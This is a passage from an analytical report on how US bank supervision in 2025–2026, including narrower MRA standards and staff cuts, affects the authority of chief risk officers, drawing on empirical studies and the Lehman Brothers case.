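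The examiners first have to decide whether this justifies an MRA. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an April memo to Federal Reserve staff, sets out the current approach. A loss of that size counts as "significant harm" under the memo, but the examiners also need evidence that such a loss has a significant probability if the bank doesn't change its practice.

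If they have it, they present the finding to management at a final meeting. The written report, which goes to management and the board, should not differ materially from what they said there. It also has to be specific enough for a typical bank employee to understand what is wrong and what practice would be acceptable.

The CRO may have made the same complaint for a year, but now the directors have it in writing from the supervisor, and the head of lending has to explain how the bank will fix it. At a large bank holding company, a Federal Reserve rule makes the CRO responsible for reporting weaknesses in risk management to the risk committee and getting them resolved. The CRO might propose new property valuations, a test of how falling rents would affect the loans, and no growth in property lending until both are done.

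Internal audit then checks whether lenders follow the new procedure. If examiners consider the audit function effective and its check satisfactory, they should rely on that check and close the MRA promptly. They should no longer keep the finding open to see whether the improvement lasts. If it doesn't last, they can issue a new MRA or take stronger action. If the bank never makes the correction, examiners can lower its rating or begin an enforcement action.

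When a bank identifies a deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, the Federal Reserve presumes that the problem merits only a nonbinding "supervisory observation". This gives the CRO an argument for acting before the examiners arrive, but it will persuade the chief executive only if he or she believes that examiners would otherwise find the problem and treat it as serious.

### Penalties for banks and for risk officers

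Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act contains the main US enforcement powers. An agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice, and can act early if it has reasonable cause to believe the bank is about to start one. The order can restrict the bank's growth or make it sell assets. If waiting for full proceedings could ruin the bank or harm its depositors, the agency can issue a temporary order. The FDIC can also terminate a bank's deposit insurance.

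Fines depend on the seriousness of the conduct. The agency can fine someone up to $25,000 a day, before adjustments for inflation, for recklessly engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice. To do so, it must also show a pattern of misconduct, more than a minimal loss to the bank, or a benefit to the person responsible. The maximum is higher for someone who acts knowingly and causes a substantial loss.

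These penalties apply to a bank's directors, officers and employees, including the CRO, as well as to the bank. An agency can also ban an individual from banking if it shows that the person committed misconduct, that the misconduct had a harmful effect or brought the person gain, and that it involved personal dishonesty or a willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. US agencies have penalized risk officers personally, including at Wells Fargo.

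The UK connects liability to the job more explicitly. If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement in a senior manager's area of responsibility, the regulators can penalize that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An approved CRO has written responsibilities, so it is fairly clear which failures the CRO could be penalized for.

Personal liability gives the CRO a reason to resist, and the chief executive can't easily dismiss it. "I could be fined for this" is a better argument than another forecast of property prices. A CRO who objected, told the board and kept a record is also much safer than one who went along. But the record protects the CRO even if it changes nothing, so CROs who fear penalties may write memos more often than they refuse to go along.

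The chief executive may care more about expansion. Agencies must consider the managerial resources of the banks involved when they decide on a merger, so poor risk management can hold up a purchase. A bank holding company must also be "well managed" to expand freely into some other financial businesses. These restrictions can hurt while the bank is still profitable, unlike a fine imposed after the owners have lost everything. A CRO might therefore have more influence than usual when the chief executive is planning an acquisition.

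That influence has weakened at some large banks. The Federal Reserve revised its rating system for large institutions in January 2026, and its new definition of "well managed" increased the share of institutions that qualify. So some banks gained room to expand without necessarily improving their controls.

### The 2026 rule on examination findings

The OCC and FDIC have also changed what counts as a serious finding. Their rule (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on November 2, 2026, defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", a term the statute leaves undefined, and sets a separate test for MRAs.

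A practice is unsafe or unsound if it meets two conditions. It must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation, and it must either have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or be likely, if it continues, to cause such harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Financial condition means capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Damage to the bank's reputation doesn't count unless it affects one of these.

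The test for an MRA has the same structure, but the harm need only be something that "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. Examiners can also issue an MRA for an actual violation of a banking law. The Federal Reserve's April memo uses different words for similar steps:

| Response to a financial risk | OCC and FDIC | Federal Reserve, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
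| Observation, with no action required | A weakness that falls short of an MRA | A weakness that falls short of an MRA |
| MRA | An imprudent practice that could reasonably be expected to cause material harm | A deficiency with a significant probability of significant harm |
| Enforcement for an unsafe or unsound practice | An imprudent practice that is likely to cause material harm | Conduct with an abnormal probability of abnormal harm |

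"Abnormal" here means substantially higher than normal or significant. All these tests also allow supervisors to act after serious financial harm has occurred.

Under the new OCC and FDIC rule, the CRO could still get help with the property loans. Some commenters wanted examiners to be able to issue MRAs for heavy concentrations in particular types of customers. The agencies answered that their standard allows for foreseeable economic shocks, including outcomes that are not the most likely. A large property portfolio with careless lending could therefore justify an MRA before prices fall. A large portfolio alone might not, because the bank must also have acted imprudently.

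The CRO will get less help with weak procedures that haven't yet threatened the bank's finances. Suppose lenders fail to document why they approved exceptions to the bank's lending policy. If examiners can't connect this to material harm or a violation of law, they can only make an observation. The bank doesn't have to respond, submit a plan or tell its board. Examiners aren't allowed to track whether it makes changes. They also aren't allowed to turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it through several examinations, unless the bank or its environment has changed.

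An observation still has some force. Examiners may mention it to the directors informally, and they can use the underlying facts to support the bank's rating. The CRO can also raise it with the board. But the chief executive can correctly reply that the supervisor has left the decision to the bank.

The agencies apply the tests more strictly to larger, more complex and otherwise riskier banks, where a smaller amount of harm counts as material and examiners may look at individual business lines instead of the whole bank. A CRO at a large, complex bank therefore has a better chance that examiners will treat a problem in one division as serious. The agencies set no fixed percentages or dollar amounts, so much still depends on the examiner's judgment.

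Technology problems can also qualify if they are likely to become expensive. The agencies gave the example of outdated operating systems that attackers commonly exploit to interrupt a bank's services. Technology and operational risk were the largest category of outstanding Federal Reserve findings at smaller US banks at the end of 2025, so a test that excluded these problems entirely would have removed a large part of what examiners currently ask banks to fix.

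### Violations, guidelines and individuals

The agencies intend to issue MRAs only for "substantive" violations of law. These include repeated or widespread violations, those with more than a minimal effect on customers or the bank's finances, and misconduct by insiders. For other violations, they can require the bank to fix the problem but generally can't demand more. On September 1, 2026, the OCC proposed a further rule on such violations, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine.

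Failing to follow the agencies' guidelines doesn't count as a violation of law for this purpose. This matters to the CRO because guidelines contain much of what the OCC expects of a risk function. If a bank keeps its CRO away from the board, examiners can't issue an MRA merely because the guidelines call for direct access. They would have to show that the arrangement could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Under a separate part of the statute, however, the OCC can demand a plan for meeting the guidelines, and it can issue a public order against a bank that fails to produce or carry out an acceptable plan.

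The new definition of an unsafe or unsound practice does not cover individuals. The agencies had proposed to include them, but commenters pointed out that one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a very large bank, so someone could approve terrible loans there, escape any penalty and then do the same at a smaller bank. The agencies agreed, and they will continue to judge individuals under their previous standards and the case law.

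At a large bank, conduct too minor to make the bank liable under the new definition might therefore still expose the CRO to a penalty. So the CRO may have as much reason as before to object, while the chief executive has less reason to fear that the agency will act against the bank. But the old standards still apply to individuals, including the chief executive, who could be personally liable for overruling the CRO if the agency can prove its case.

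### Why the agencies narrowed their findings

The agencies want examiners and bank managers to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause serious losses. They argue that too many findings about policies and paperwork distract from those risks and interfere with decisions that belong to the bank. One supporter among the 36 commenters said a high percentage of findings concerned nonfinancial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Another objected that MRAs had shifted regulation from public rulemaking into private instructions to individual banks.

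The OCC also expects the 986 institutions it supervises to save a combined $100 million or more a year, mainly because they will have fewer MRAs to deal with. Banks often hire consultants for this work, and top firms charge $300 to $1,200 an hour.

Opponents argued that examiners would now step in too late. If a practice has to be likely to cause material harm, they said, supervisors may miss unlikely but very damaging events. Some wanted a standard of reasonably foreseeable harm for enforcement as well as for MRAs. Others warned that banks would improve their financial results at the expense of their controls, and that weak procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble. One commenter cited the 2008 crisis as evidence that written rules can't keep up with changes in banks' products.

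The agencies replied that their experience didn't support the claim about early signs, but published no figures to show this. They also pointed to Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. They argued that a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022, so under the new standard examiners could have issued an MRA about the bank's vulnerability.

That reply shows that the standard would have permitted a finding, but not that an examiner would have made one. Tarullo's account of supervisors who follow their leaders' priorities suggests that examiners may not issue findings even when the standard permits them, especially when their leaders have just told them to issue fewer. An examiner who is unsure whether a loss is foreseeable can now avoid an argument by making an observation instead.

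The OCC acknowledges that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks, raise the cost of fixing them and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure. It considers this unlikely because examiners will concentrate on the biggest financial risks, and says the number of failures could even fall. It also says the net effect will depend on its own policies and on how bank managers respond. Managers could use the extra freedom to give the CRO more responsibility or to ignore the CRO more often.

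The agencies' description of MRAs contains one inconsistency. According to the Federal Register notice, a bank must take corrective action in response to an MRA, but failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice. To penalize the bank, the agency would need to prove that the underlying problem met the stricter test or find another legal basis. Most banks will probably still comply, since the agency also controls their ratings and decides on their applications, but a bank that wants to resist now has clearer grounds.

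### The Federal Reserve's parallel guidance

The Federal Reserve made similar changes through instructions to its staff, which it could issue without the public comment process that the OCC and FDIC went through. It adopted the first version in October 2025. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the instructions would "sharpen" the Fed's focus and create "a more effective supervisory framework" (Fortune, 2025). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the April 2026 version favors banks on both procedure and substance.

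Under the April memo, examiners are to estimate the probability and severity of harm in good faith, with enough evidence to make the estimate plausible. This burden is lower than proving that a loss will occur, but it is still hard to meet for the risks a CRO worries about, because a bank may have no recent experience of the event. The vice chair or her delegate can grant exceptions where the law permits.

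The Federal Reserve has also cut back on "horizontal reviews", in which examiners look at the same issue at several banks. Examiners may still identify best practices in these reviews but shouldn't criticize a bank for not adopting them. The OCC and FDIC take the same view of best practices. CROs who want a larger budget therefore have to show that their bank's own controls are inadequate. They can no longer warn that examiners will mark the bank down for having weaker controls than its rivals.

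The memo encourages banks to tell senior Federal Reserve officials when examiners don't follow the principles. This could stop examiners from making vague or excessive demands, but it might also make them hesitate over a difficult judgment.

The new approach also applies to old findings. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began to review all its outstanding MRAs on safety and soundness. By the end of March it had closed some that banks had already fixed, and closed or downgraded others that didn't meet the new principles. The number of outstanding findings at US banks with less than $100 billion in assets had already fallen in 2025, to roughly its level before the 2023 failures. A lower count could mean that banks have fixed their problems, that the standard has changed, or both, so it is a poor measure of whether banks have become safer.

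The Federal Reserve issued another version of the principles on September 24, 2026, to cover further issues, so some details of the April memo may have changed. The OCC announced in August that it had also rewritten its internal manuals on MRAs and enforcement, which suggests that the new approach will affect examiners' daily work.

### The proposal to exempt most large banks from risk-governance guidelines

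A separate OCC proposal, issued in December 2025, would affect the CRO's position more directly. It would raise the asset threshold for the OCC's risk-governance guidelines from $50 billion to $700 billion in average assets. According to PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* (2025), the number of covered institutions would fall from 38 to 8. A legal update on Mondaq counts organizations instead, which would fall from 31 to 5. The counts probably differ because one organization can own several covered banks.

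The OCC says the higher threshold would reduce the regulatory burden and focus the guidelines on the banks that pose the greatest risk to the banking system. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OCC Proposes to Raise Threshold for Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards* (2026), most large institutions would be free to choose a risk-governance framework that suits them better. The OCC also asked for suggestions on making the guidelines less prescriptive for the banks they would still cover.

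Comments were due by March 2, 2026. The OCC does not appear to have adopted a final rule, so the $50 billion threshold still seems to be in force.

If the proposal becomes final, a national bank with $300 billion in assets would usually no longer have to meet the guidelines' expectations about the CRO's appointment, pay and access to the board, though it could keep these arrangements voluntarily. The OCC could still apply the guidelines to a smaller bank whose operations it considers highly complex or unusually risky. The Federal Reserve separately requires large bank holding companies to have a CRO who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Many CROs would therefore still have a direct route to directors, but the OCC would no longer routinely expect the risk function at the bank itself to tell the board when it disagreed with the chief executive.

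## Statistical studies: officers required by law, and supervision added or cut

The powers in these legal texts help a CRO only if they change how banks behave. An ideal test would compare banks with and without a CRO, under both strict and lax supervision. If CROs depend on supervisors, appointing one should reduce risk more at the strictly supervised banks. Economists can't run that experiment, so they have instead used differences created by a new law, an office move and the uneven sizes of banks across the Federal Reserve's districts. Each study below examines differences in either CROs or supervision, but not both.

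### Banks that had to appoint a CRO

Simply comparing banks with and without a CRO would be misleading, because banks usually choose whether to have one. A bank may appoint a CRO because it is cautious, or because it plans to take more risk and needs someone to manage it. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) instead looked at banks that the Dodd-Frank Act required to have a CRO.

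Their sample was 94 publicly traded US bank holding companies from 2005 to 2015. Fifty-two were above the $10 billion threshold for a board risk committee in both 2010, when the law passed, and 2014, and 14 of those had no such committee in 2010. Four of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold for a CRO did not have one. The researchers compared the banks that lacked a committee or CRO with banks above the same threshold that already had one. They measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

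This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose risk falls by 10 points at the banks that had to change and by 12 points at the others. Researchers assume that, without the new requirement, risk would have fallen by the same amount in both groups, for example because of a calmer economy or other parts of the law. They therefore attribute the 2-point gap to the requirement and conclude that it made the first group riskier than it would otherwise have been, even though both groups became safer. This conclusion is valid only if the assumption holds.

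Required risk committees made no measurable difference to share-price risk. Required CROs seemed to increase it, by about 23% of the median bank's level, but that result comes from only four banks and disappears when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. Risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a CRO, so it had further to fall afterwards. That alone could make the four banks that had to add a CRO look worse. The researchers also found no significant effect of CROs on banks' estimated chance of default or on their derivatives trading.

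Their other method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above and just below a size threshold. A bank with $11 billion in assets is much like one with $9 billion, except that the law requires only the larger one to have a risk committee. Among banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets, the researchers again found no significant effect. They couldn't repeat the test for CROs because only three usable banks were close enough to the $50 billion threshold.

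Risk fell sharply after the law passed, both at the banks that had to change and at those that didn't. Some of the fall was probably recovery from the crisis. Without 2008 and 2009, the fall is still statistically significant in the tests of risk committees, but not in the smaller test of CROs.

The study partly fits the claim that CROs depend on supervisors. Creating the office did little by itself, while something that affected all the banks, perhaps including tougher supervision, coincided with lower risk. But every bank in the sample had a supervisor before and after the law, so the study can't show what a CRO would achieve without one. The results also fit the view that CROs make little difference even with a supervisor's backing, since the four new CROs had that backing and there is no sign that they reduced risk.

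It is also unclear how much changed at those four banks. The researchers counted an executive as a CRO only if the title contained the word "risk", so a bank whose chief credit officer already did much of the job counted as having none. Such a bank might have complied with little more than a new title. Public filings didn't show whether CROs reported directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, as the rules require. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest banks may have appointed officers without giving them any power, but question how likely this is when supervisors are watching.

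### Banks with stronger risk functions

A CRO's standing may matter more than the existence of the post. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of that standing for 72 of the largest US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. The index covers 1994 to 2009 and combines six pieces of information:

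- whether the bank has a CRO or an equivalent officer
- whether the CRO is an executive officer
- whether the CRO is among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average at other banks

CROs became common at the banks faster than they gained status. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a CRO, and by 2008 all did, counting some chief credit and compliance officers as CROs. Even in 2009, fewer than half had a CRO among their five best-paid executives.

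In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, banks that had scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits, better stock returns and smaller losses on their worst days in the stock market. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by smaller worst-day losses in the next, even when the researchers compared each bank only with itself at other times.

Strong risk functions may not have caused these results, because a bank with a cautious culture might both pay its CRO well and avoid dangerous loans. Some of the study's evidence supports this explanation. Banks whose shares fell the most during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the following decade, although they had more reason than most to strengthen them. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests to separate the effect of risk functions from that of culture. They concluded that changes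 in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole relationship, but that the effects of risk appetite and risk functions are very hard to tell apart.

This study counts against the strong form of the dependence claim. All 72 banks were under the same system of federal supervision, yet the standing of their risk officers varied widely. It tended to be higher at banks with more independent directors and lower at those with long-serving chief executives. So a board can apparently do a lot to strengthen or weaken a CRO while the supervisory system stays the same. Ellul and Yerramilli begin from the premise that supervisors can't fully restrain traders and executives, so a bank needs a strong risk function of its own.

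Other research suggests that rank and reporting lines matter. Ellul and Yerramilli cite Keys and co-authors, who found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that stocks did better in 2007 and 2008 at banks whose CRO reported to the board.

A respected CRO can also make matters worse. Dobbin, Kim Pernell and Jiwook Jung, who studied 1995 to 2010, attribute only part of the growth in new derivatives to CROs' own enthusiasm. They propose that "organizational licensing" also contributed, meaning that managers of trading desks did less to police themselves once the bank had an officer in charge of risk. If that is right, a new CRO needs enough authority to make up for the caution that others give up. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant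 increase in derivatives trading at banks that had to appoint a CRO, but there were only four such banks, so they could easily have missed an increase.

### Thrifts that lost their supervisors

In 1983 supervision nearly stopped for hundreds of American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. Regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. The bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas was based in Little Rock, Arkansas, until the national board moved it to Dallas that September, officially because Dallas had better flights.

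The move was rushed and the relocation packages were small, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Of the 11 who stayed, only two worked in the field. Those two split responsibility for the district's almost 500 thrifts, which were spread over 550,000 square miles.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used the move as a natural experiment, comparing federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere from the end of 1981 to mid-1985. Both groups faced the same capital requirements and investment limits throughout, so the researchers could separate the effect of supervision from that of written rules.

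Separate examiners from the national board in Washington still visited the affected thrifts, but they mainly checked the books for rule violations, whereas the regional supervisors judged the quality of loans and managers and pressed boards to make changes. Examinations in the district fell by 28% after the move, and most of the rest took part of a day instead of several days.

Thrifts had recently gained permission to move beyond home loans, which made their risk-taking fairly easy to measure. The researchers added up each thrift's commercial property loans, its loans for buying and developing land, and its investments in subsidiaries allowed to do business that the thrift itself could not. They also looked at its growth and capital.

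| Measure | Change at affected thrifts compared with others |
|---|---|
| Higher-risk property investments, as a share of assets | Up 3.5 to 5 percentage points on average, and over 7 by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Up 15% to 21% |
| Reported capital, as a share of assets | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points |
| Core capital, without the accounting devices | Down about 1 percentage point |

The capital figures show why inspections inside a bank matter. The affected thrifts looked slightly safer on paper by counting items such as goodwill and deferred losses as capital, but their real cushion against losses shrank. Thrifts' reported capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets by the mid-1980s, so losing a percentage point was serious.

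The evidence suggests that an oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana did not distort the comparison. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighboring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Leaving out Texas barely changed the results. The researchers also matched the thrifts with local commercial banks that had similar size, lending and capital but different supervisors, and those banks showed no increase in risky lending.

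In early 1986 the other 11 districts agreed to send 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week effort. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 number, and risky lending stopped increasing. The visitors didn't know these thrifts, so their presence and the expectation that they would act may have mattered as much as any special insight.

By then much of the damage was done. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision raised the odds of failure by 30%, which implies about 24 extra failures and $5.4 billion in losses to the deposit insurer. These are rough calculations. They also find that failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as failed thrifts elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed, so the insurer had more bad thrifts to close and was slower to close them.

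Well-capitalized and poorly capitalized thrifts reacted about equally when the supervisors left, although the simple theory of moral hazard predicts that those with the least capital would react most. Perhaps nearly all of them had too little capital for the difference to matter. Or perhaps managers wanted to grow for reasons of their own, such as higher pay, and supervisors had been holding them back.

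This is the strongest evidence here that supervision reduces risk, because the supervisors left for reasons unrelated to the thrifts. But it isn't direct evidence about CROs, a post that hardly existed in 1983. Someone at these thrifts may have objected to the new property loans and lost the argument because no supervisor was likely to ask about them. The financial reports that Kandrac and Schlusche used wouldn't show such a dispute.

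### Banks that get extra attention

Most changes in supervision are less drastic. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied what happens when a bank gets more of its supervisors' time. Supervisors spend more time on banks that are large or in trouble, so directly comparing banks that get more attention with banks that get less would make supervision look harmful.

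The researchers got around this problem by using the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from 1913 and no longer match the distribution of banks. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A bank with $26 billion in assets can therefore be the most important one in the St. Louis district, but would stand out much less in New York.

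Confidential records of supervisors' hours from 2006 to 2014 confirmed that a bank's size rank within its district affects how closely supervisors watch it. The five largest banks in each district, and any others close in size to the fifth, got more than twice as many hours as the researchers would expect from their size, complexity, performance and ratings. The researchers then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

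The top-ranked banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans relative to their total lending, and their earnings and stock returns were less volatile. The difference was larger in downturns. The researchers estimated that 20% more supervisory hours were associated with earnings that were 9% to 10% less volatile, which reduced the risk of default as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and didn't grow significantly more slowly.

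This makes it less likely that supervisors reduce risk merely by stopping banks from lending. But the study is weaker evidence of cause than the thrift study, because being the biggest bank in a region might itself make a bank safer. It might have more loyal customers, for instance, or more valuable future business to protect. Hirtle and colleagues tried to allow for this but acknowledge that they couldn't rule it out. The comparison also excludes the very largest US banks, because there are no similar banks to match them with.

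The study comes closest to the dependence claim in discussing why supervision works. It suggests, but doesn't test, that supervisors may cause a bank to give more weight to the concerns of its risk managers, whose views are often closer to the supervisors' than to those of the business heads. Supervisors might equally have reduced risk by asking for better data, by passing on good practices from other banks, or by dealing directly with the chief executive, in which case the CRO would have gained nothing.

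### What examiners learn, and what banks do about it

A chief executive has more to fear from an examiner who can find things that outsiders can't. In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much examiners find that outsiders don't. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023, each of which ended in a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). They predicted each rating from the bank's previous rating, its financial reports and, where available, its stock-market data, then looked at how far the actual rating differed from the prediction.

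The prediction explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings, so most of what an examiner concludes is no surprise to anyone who has the earlier rating and the accounts. The average departure was about a fifth of a grade. It was larger when examiners had better access to private information:

- Departures were 12% smaller in off-site examinations than in on-site ones.
- They were 15% smaller when the examiner's office was more than 50 miles from the bank than when it was within 25 miles.
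- They were about 20% smaller at publicly traded banks, where analysts and investors have already brought more information to light.

Banks reacted strongly to ratings that were worse than predicted. After a rating one grade worse, a bank's assets were 5.9% lower in the following year than they would otherwise have been, a difference of $590 million for a bank with $10 billion in assets. Loans fell by 2.1 percentage points as a share of assets, and capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The head of lending will therefore notice the effects of a worse rating that a CRO warns about.

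Beyhaghi and colleagues treat examiners' departures from predicted ratings as a mixture of private information and judgment, and they argue that the information matters. Their evidence on lenient ratings makes that optimism hard to share. Banks with better ratings than predicted had slightly more bad loans the next year, when they should have had fewer if examiners had found hidden strengths. Those ratings look more like mistakes, or like a signal to the banks that they could relax. Banks' reaction to harsh ratings doesn't settle the matter either, since a bank would probably cut back after a harsh rating even if the examiner was wrong.

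A CRO's outside support also depends partly on which examiner reviews the bank, and when. An examiner who rated other banks one grade more harshly than predicted tended to rate the next bank a quarter of a grade more harshly too. Compared with the prediction, average ratings were most lenient during the 2007 to 2009 crisis and harshest in 2014. They became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. The paper describes this as leniency in booms and strictness after crises, though ratings were most lenient during the crisis itself. Perhaps examiners were slow to downgrade banks whose finances were collapsing.

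Strict supervision also has drawbacks. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) compares supervisors of differing strictness during the same crisis and finds that stricter ones made troubled banks admit more of their losses and closed them sooner. This saved the deposit insurer money but could reduce lending. Hirtle and colleagues found no such reduction, possibly because they studied routine attention to mostly healthy banks. A CRO at a healthy bank can plausibly argue that satisfying the supervisors does the bank little harm, but the chief executive of a weak bank has more reason to want to avoid scrutiny.

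### The US cutback since 2025

The United States is now running something like the 1983 experiment nationally. The Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%, according to an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Tarullo cites. The OCC and the FDIC have also cut staff.

Examiners also began to drop findings long before the OCC and FDIC rule on unsafe or unsound practices took effect in November 2026. Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Tells Staff to Narrow Bank Examinations Ahead of Final Rule* (2026) reports that the FDIC told examiners in a December 2025 memo to review their existing findings and restructure or close those that didn't match the new focus on material financial risks. To keep a finding open, examiners had to show how the problem put the bank's stability at risk, and a breach of procedure was no longer enough. The Federal Reserve started its own review of old findings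 two months later.

Under the memo, examiners could still keep findings that met the new test, raise concerns about loans that didn't yet pose a significant risk, and monitor threats such as cyberattacks. Joseph Silvia, a lawyer who represents financial institutions, told Bloomberg Law that he didn't expect examiners to close findings before they had a complete record.

With fewer staff, supervisors have to rely more on the bank's own checks. Risk managers in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, a Risk.net article, warn that the US is substituting auditors for supervisors, and they expect business units to put more pressure on audit teams as a result. Internal auditors face the same problem as CROs because they also work for the bank, and business units have more reason to pressure an auditor whose approval is enough to close a supervisor's finding. If CROs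 need outside backing, auditors probably do too, and giving auditors more of the supervisors' work is no substitute for it.

The effects of the cutback are much harder to isolate than those of the move to Dallas. In 1983 the supervisors in one district left suddenly while the rules stayed the same. Since 2025 the agencies have cut staff, closed findings and rewritten their standards nationwide, all at about the same time. Banks could also prepare for the changes in advance. A before-and-after comparison would therefore mix the effects of supervision with those of new rules, interest rates and the economy.

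If the OCC adopts its higher threshold for the risk-governance guidelines, researchers could compare the national banks no longer covered with similar state-chartered banks, which the guidelines never covered. They could also compare banks just inside and just outside the new limit for the 18-month examination cycle. Rezende and Wu, cited by Hirtle and colleagues, used earlier cutoffs of this kind and found that banks examined more often had higher profits and lower loan losses.

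### How to detect an effect on CROs

None of the studies described here measures how a CRO's authority changes when supervision changes. Ellul and Yerramilli measured authority but not supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche, Hirtle and colleagues, and Beyhaghi and colleagues measured supervision and its results, but not what happened to risk officers.

Researchers could start with Ellul and Yerramilli's index and track the rank and pay of CROs and the activity of risk committees from before 2025 to several years afterwards. If CROs depend heavily on supervisors, their standing should fall most at the banks that lose the most supervision. If their authority comes mainly from boards, their standing should hold steady. It might even rise if directors decide they need a stronger CRO because they can no longer rely on an examiner.

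Pay and rank are imperfect measures of how much a bank listens to its CRO. A bank might pay its CRO less because there is less regulatory paperwork to manage, but listen just as much. US companies also have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, so Ellul and Yerramilli had to estimate it for most CROs. Records of disputes would be better evidence if they showed how often lenders exceeded their limits, how often the CRO objected, how often management went ahead anyway, and whether the CRO was still there a year later. Banks have some of this information and examiners can ask for it, but outsiders rarely see it.

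Privately held banks also don't publish the annual filings and proxy statements that Ellul and Yerramilli used to build their index. Public data on these banks would be the most useful. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that on-site examiners add the most there, so CROs at these banks may have the most to lose when examiners stay away.

Loan losses will also be slow to show whether the current cutback weakens CROs. At the thrifts, risky lending increased within about two years, while failures continued for the rest of the decade. If it does weaken CROs, the first signs are likely to be faster growth, heavier concentrations in property and more exceptions to lending policy.

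Researchers with access to Federal Reserve records could already test whether CROs had higher rank and pay at banks that got extra attention from supervisors only because they were big for their district. The data on supervisors' hours begin in 2006 and Ellul and Yerramilli's index runs to 2009, so researchers could combine four years of both.

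## Case reports: risk officers who were overruled, removed or missing

Most disputes between a CRO and a business head stay inside the firm. After a collapse or scandal, official investigators can read the emails and question the people involved, and some of their findings become public. Risk officers at HBOS, Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo, which had full bank supervision, did not obviously do better than those at Lehman Brothers and MF Global, which nobody supervised closely. If CROs depend on supervisors, their objections should have counted for least at Lehman and MF Global.

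### Lehman Brothers under voluntary supervision

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 deepened the financial crisis, had about 450 risk managers, and the industry ranked them among the best, according to *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010). The bankruptcy court had appointed Valukas, a lawyer, to find out why Lehman failed.

Lehman's main control was a limit on "risk appetite", the amount it was prepared to lose in a year from market movements, defaults by trading partners and other events. The finance department calculated the limit for the whole firm, and top executives approved it. The CRO, Madelyn Antoncic, contributed to the calculation but did not decide the limit.

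In 2006 Lehman set out to grow by investing more of its own money in commercial property, takeover loans and private equity. Press reports before the bankruptcy said that Lehman removed Antoncic, its chief risk officer, in 2007 because she opposed building up these hard-to-sell assets. Lehman moved her to government relations and later put its former finance chief in charge of risk.

Her department's figures amounted to objections, and executives kept overriding them. In 2006 and 2007 the risk function reported to the head of a business line. In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in the apartment owner Archstone, although the deal would clearly take it over its limits. It left a $2.3 billion stake in the deal out of its risk calculation until August. After it included the stake, it was over the firm-wide limit for months. Executives ended the breach by raising the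 limit, which went from $2.3 billion to $4 billion between December 2006 and December 2007. In his testimony to Congress, *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) added that executives had also stopped enforcing a cap on the size of single deals because it was losing the firm profitable business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, knew about the breaches. Lehman and the four other big investment banks had joined the SEC's voluntary supervision program because the European Union would otherwise have supervised them. Lehman had assured the SEC in writing that the firm-wide limit was binding under all circumstances. In July 2007, while the calculation still left out Archstone, Antoncic told SEC staff that it was a hard limit. She later told Valukas that it wasn't "written in stone" and that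 volatile markets could justify exceeding it. In October 2007 the staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over a limit it had recently raised.

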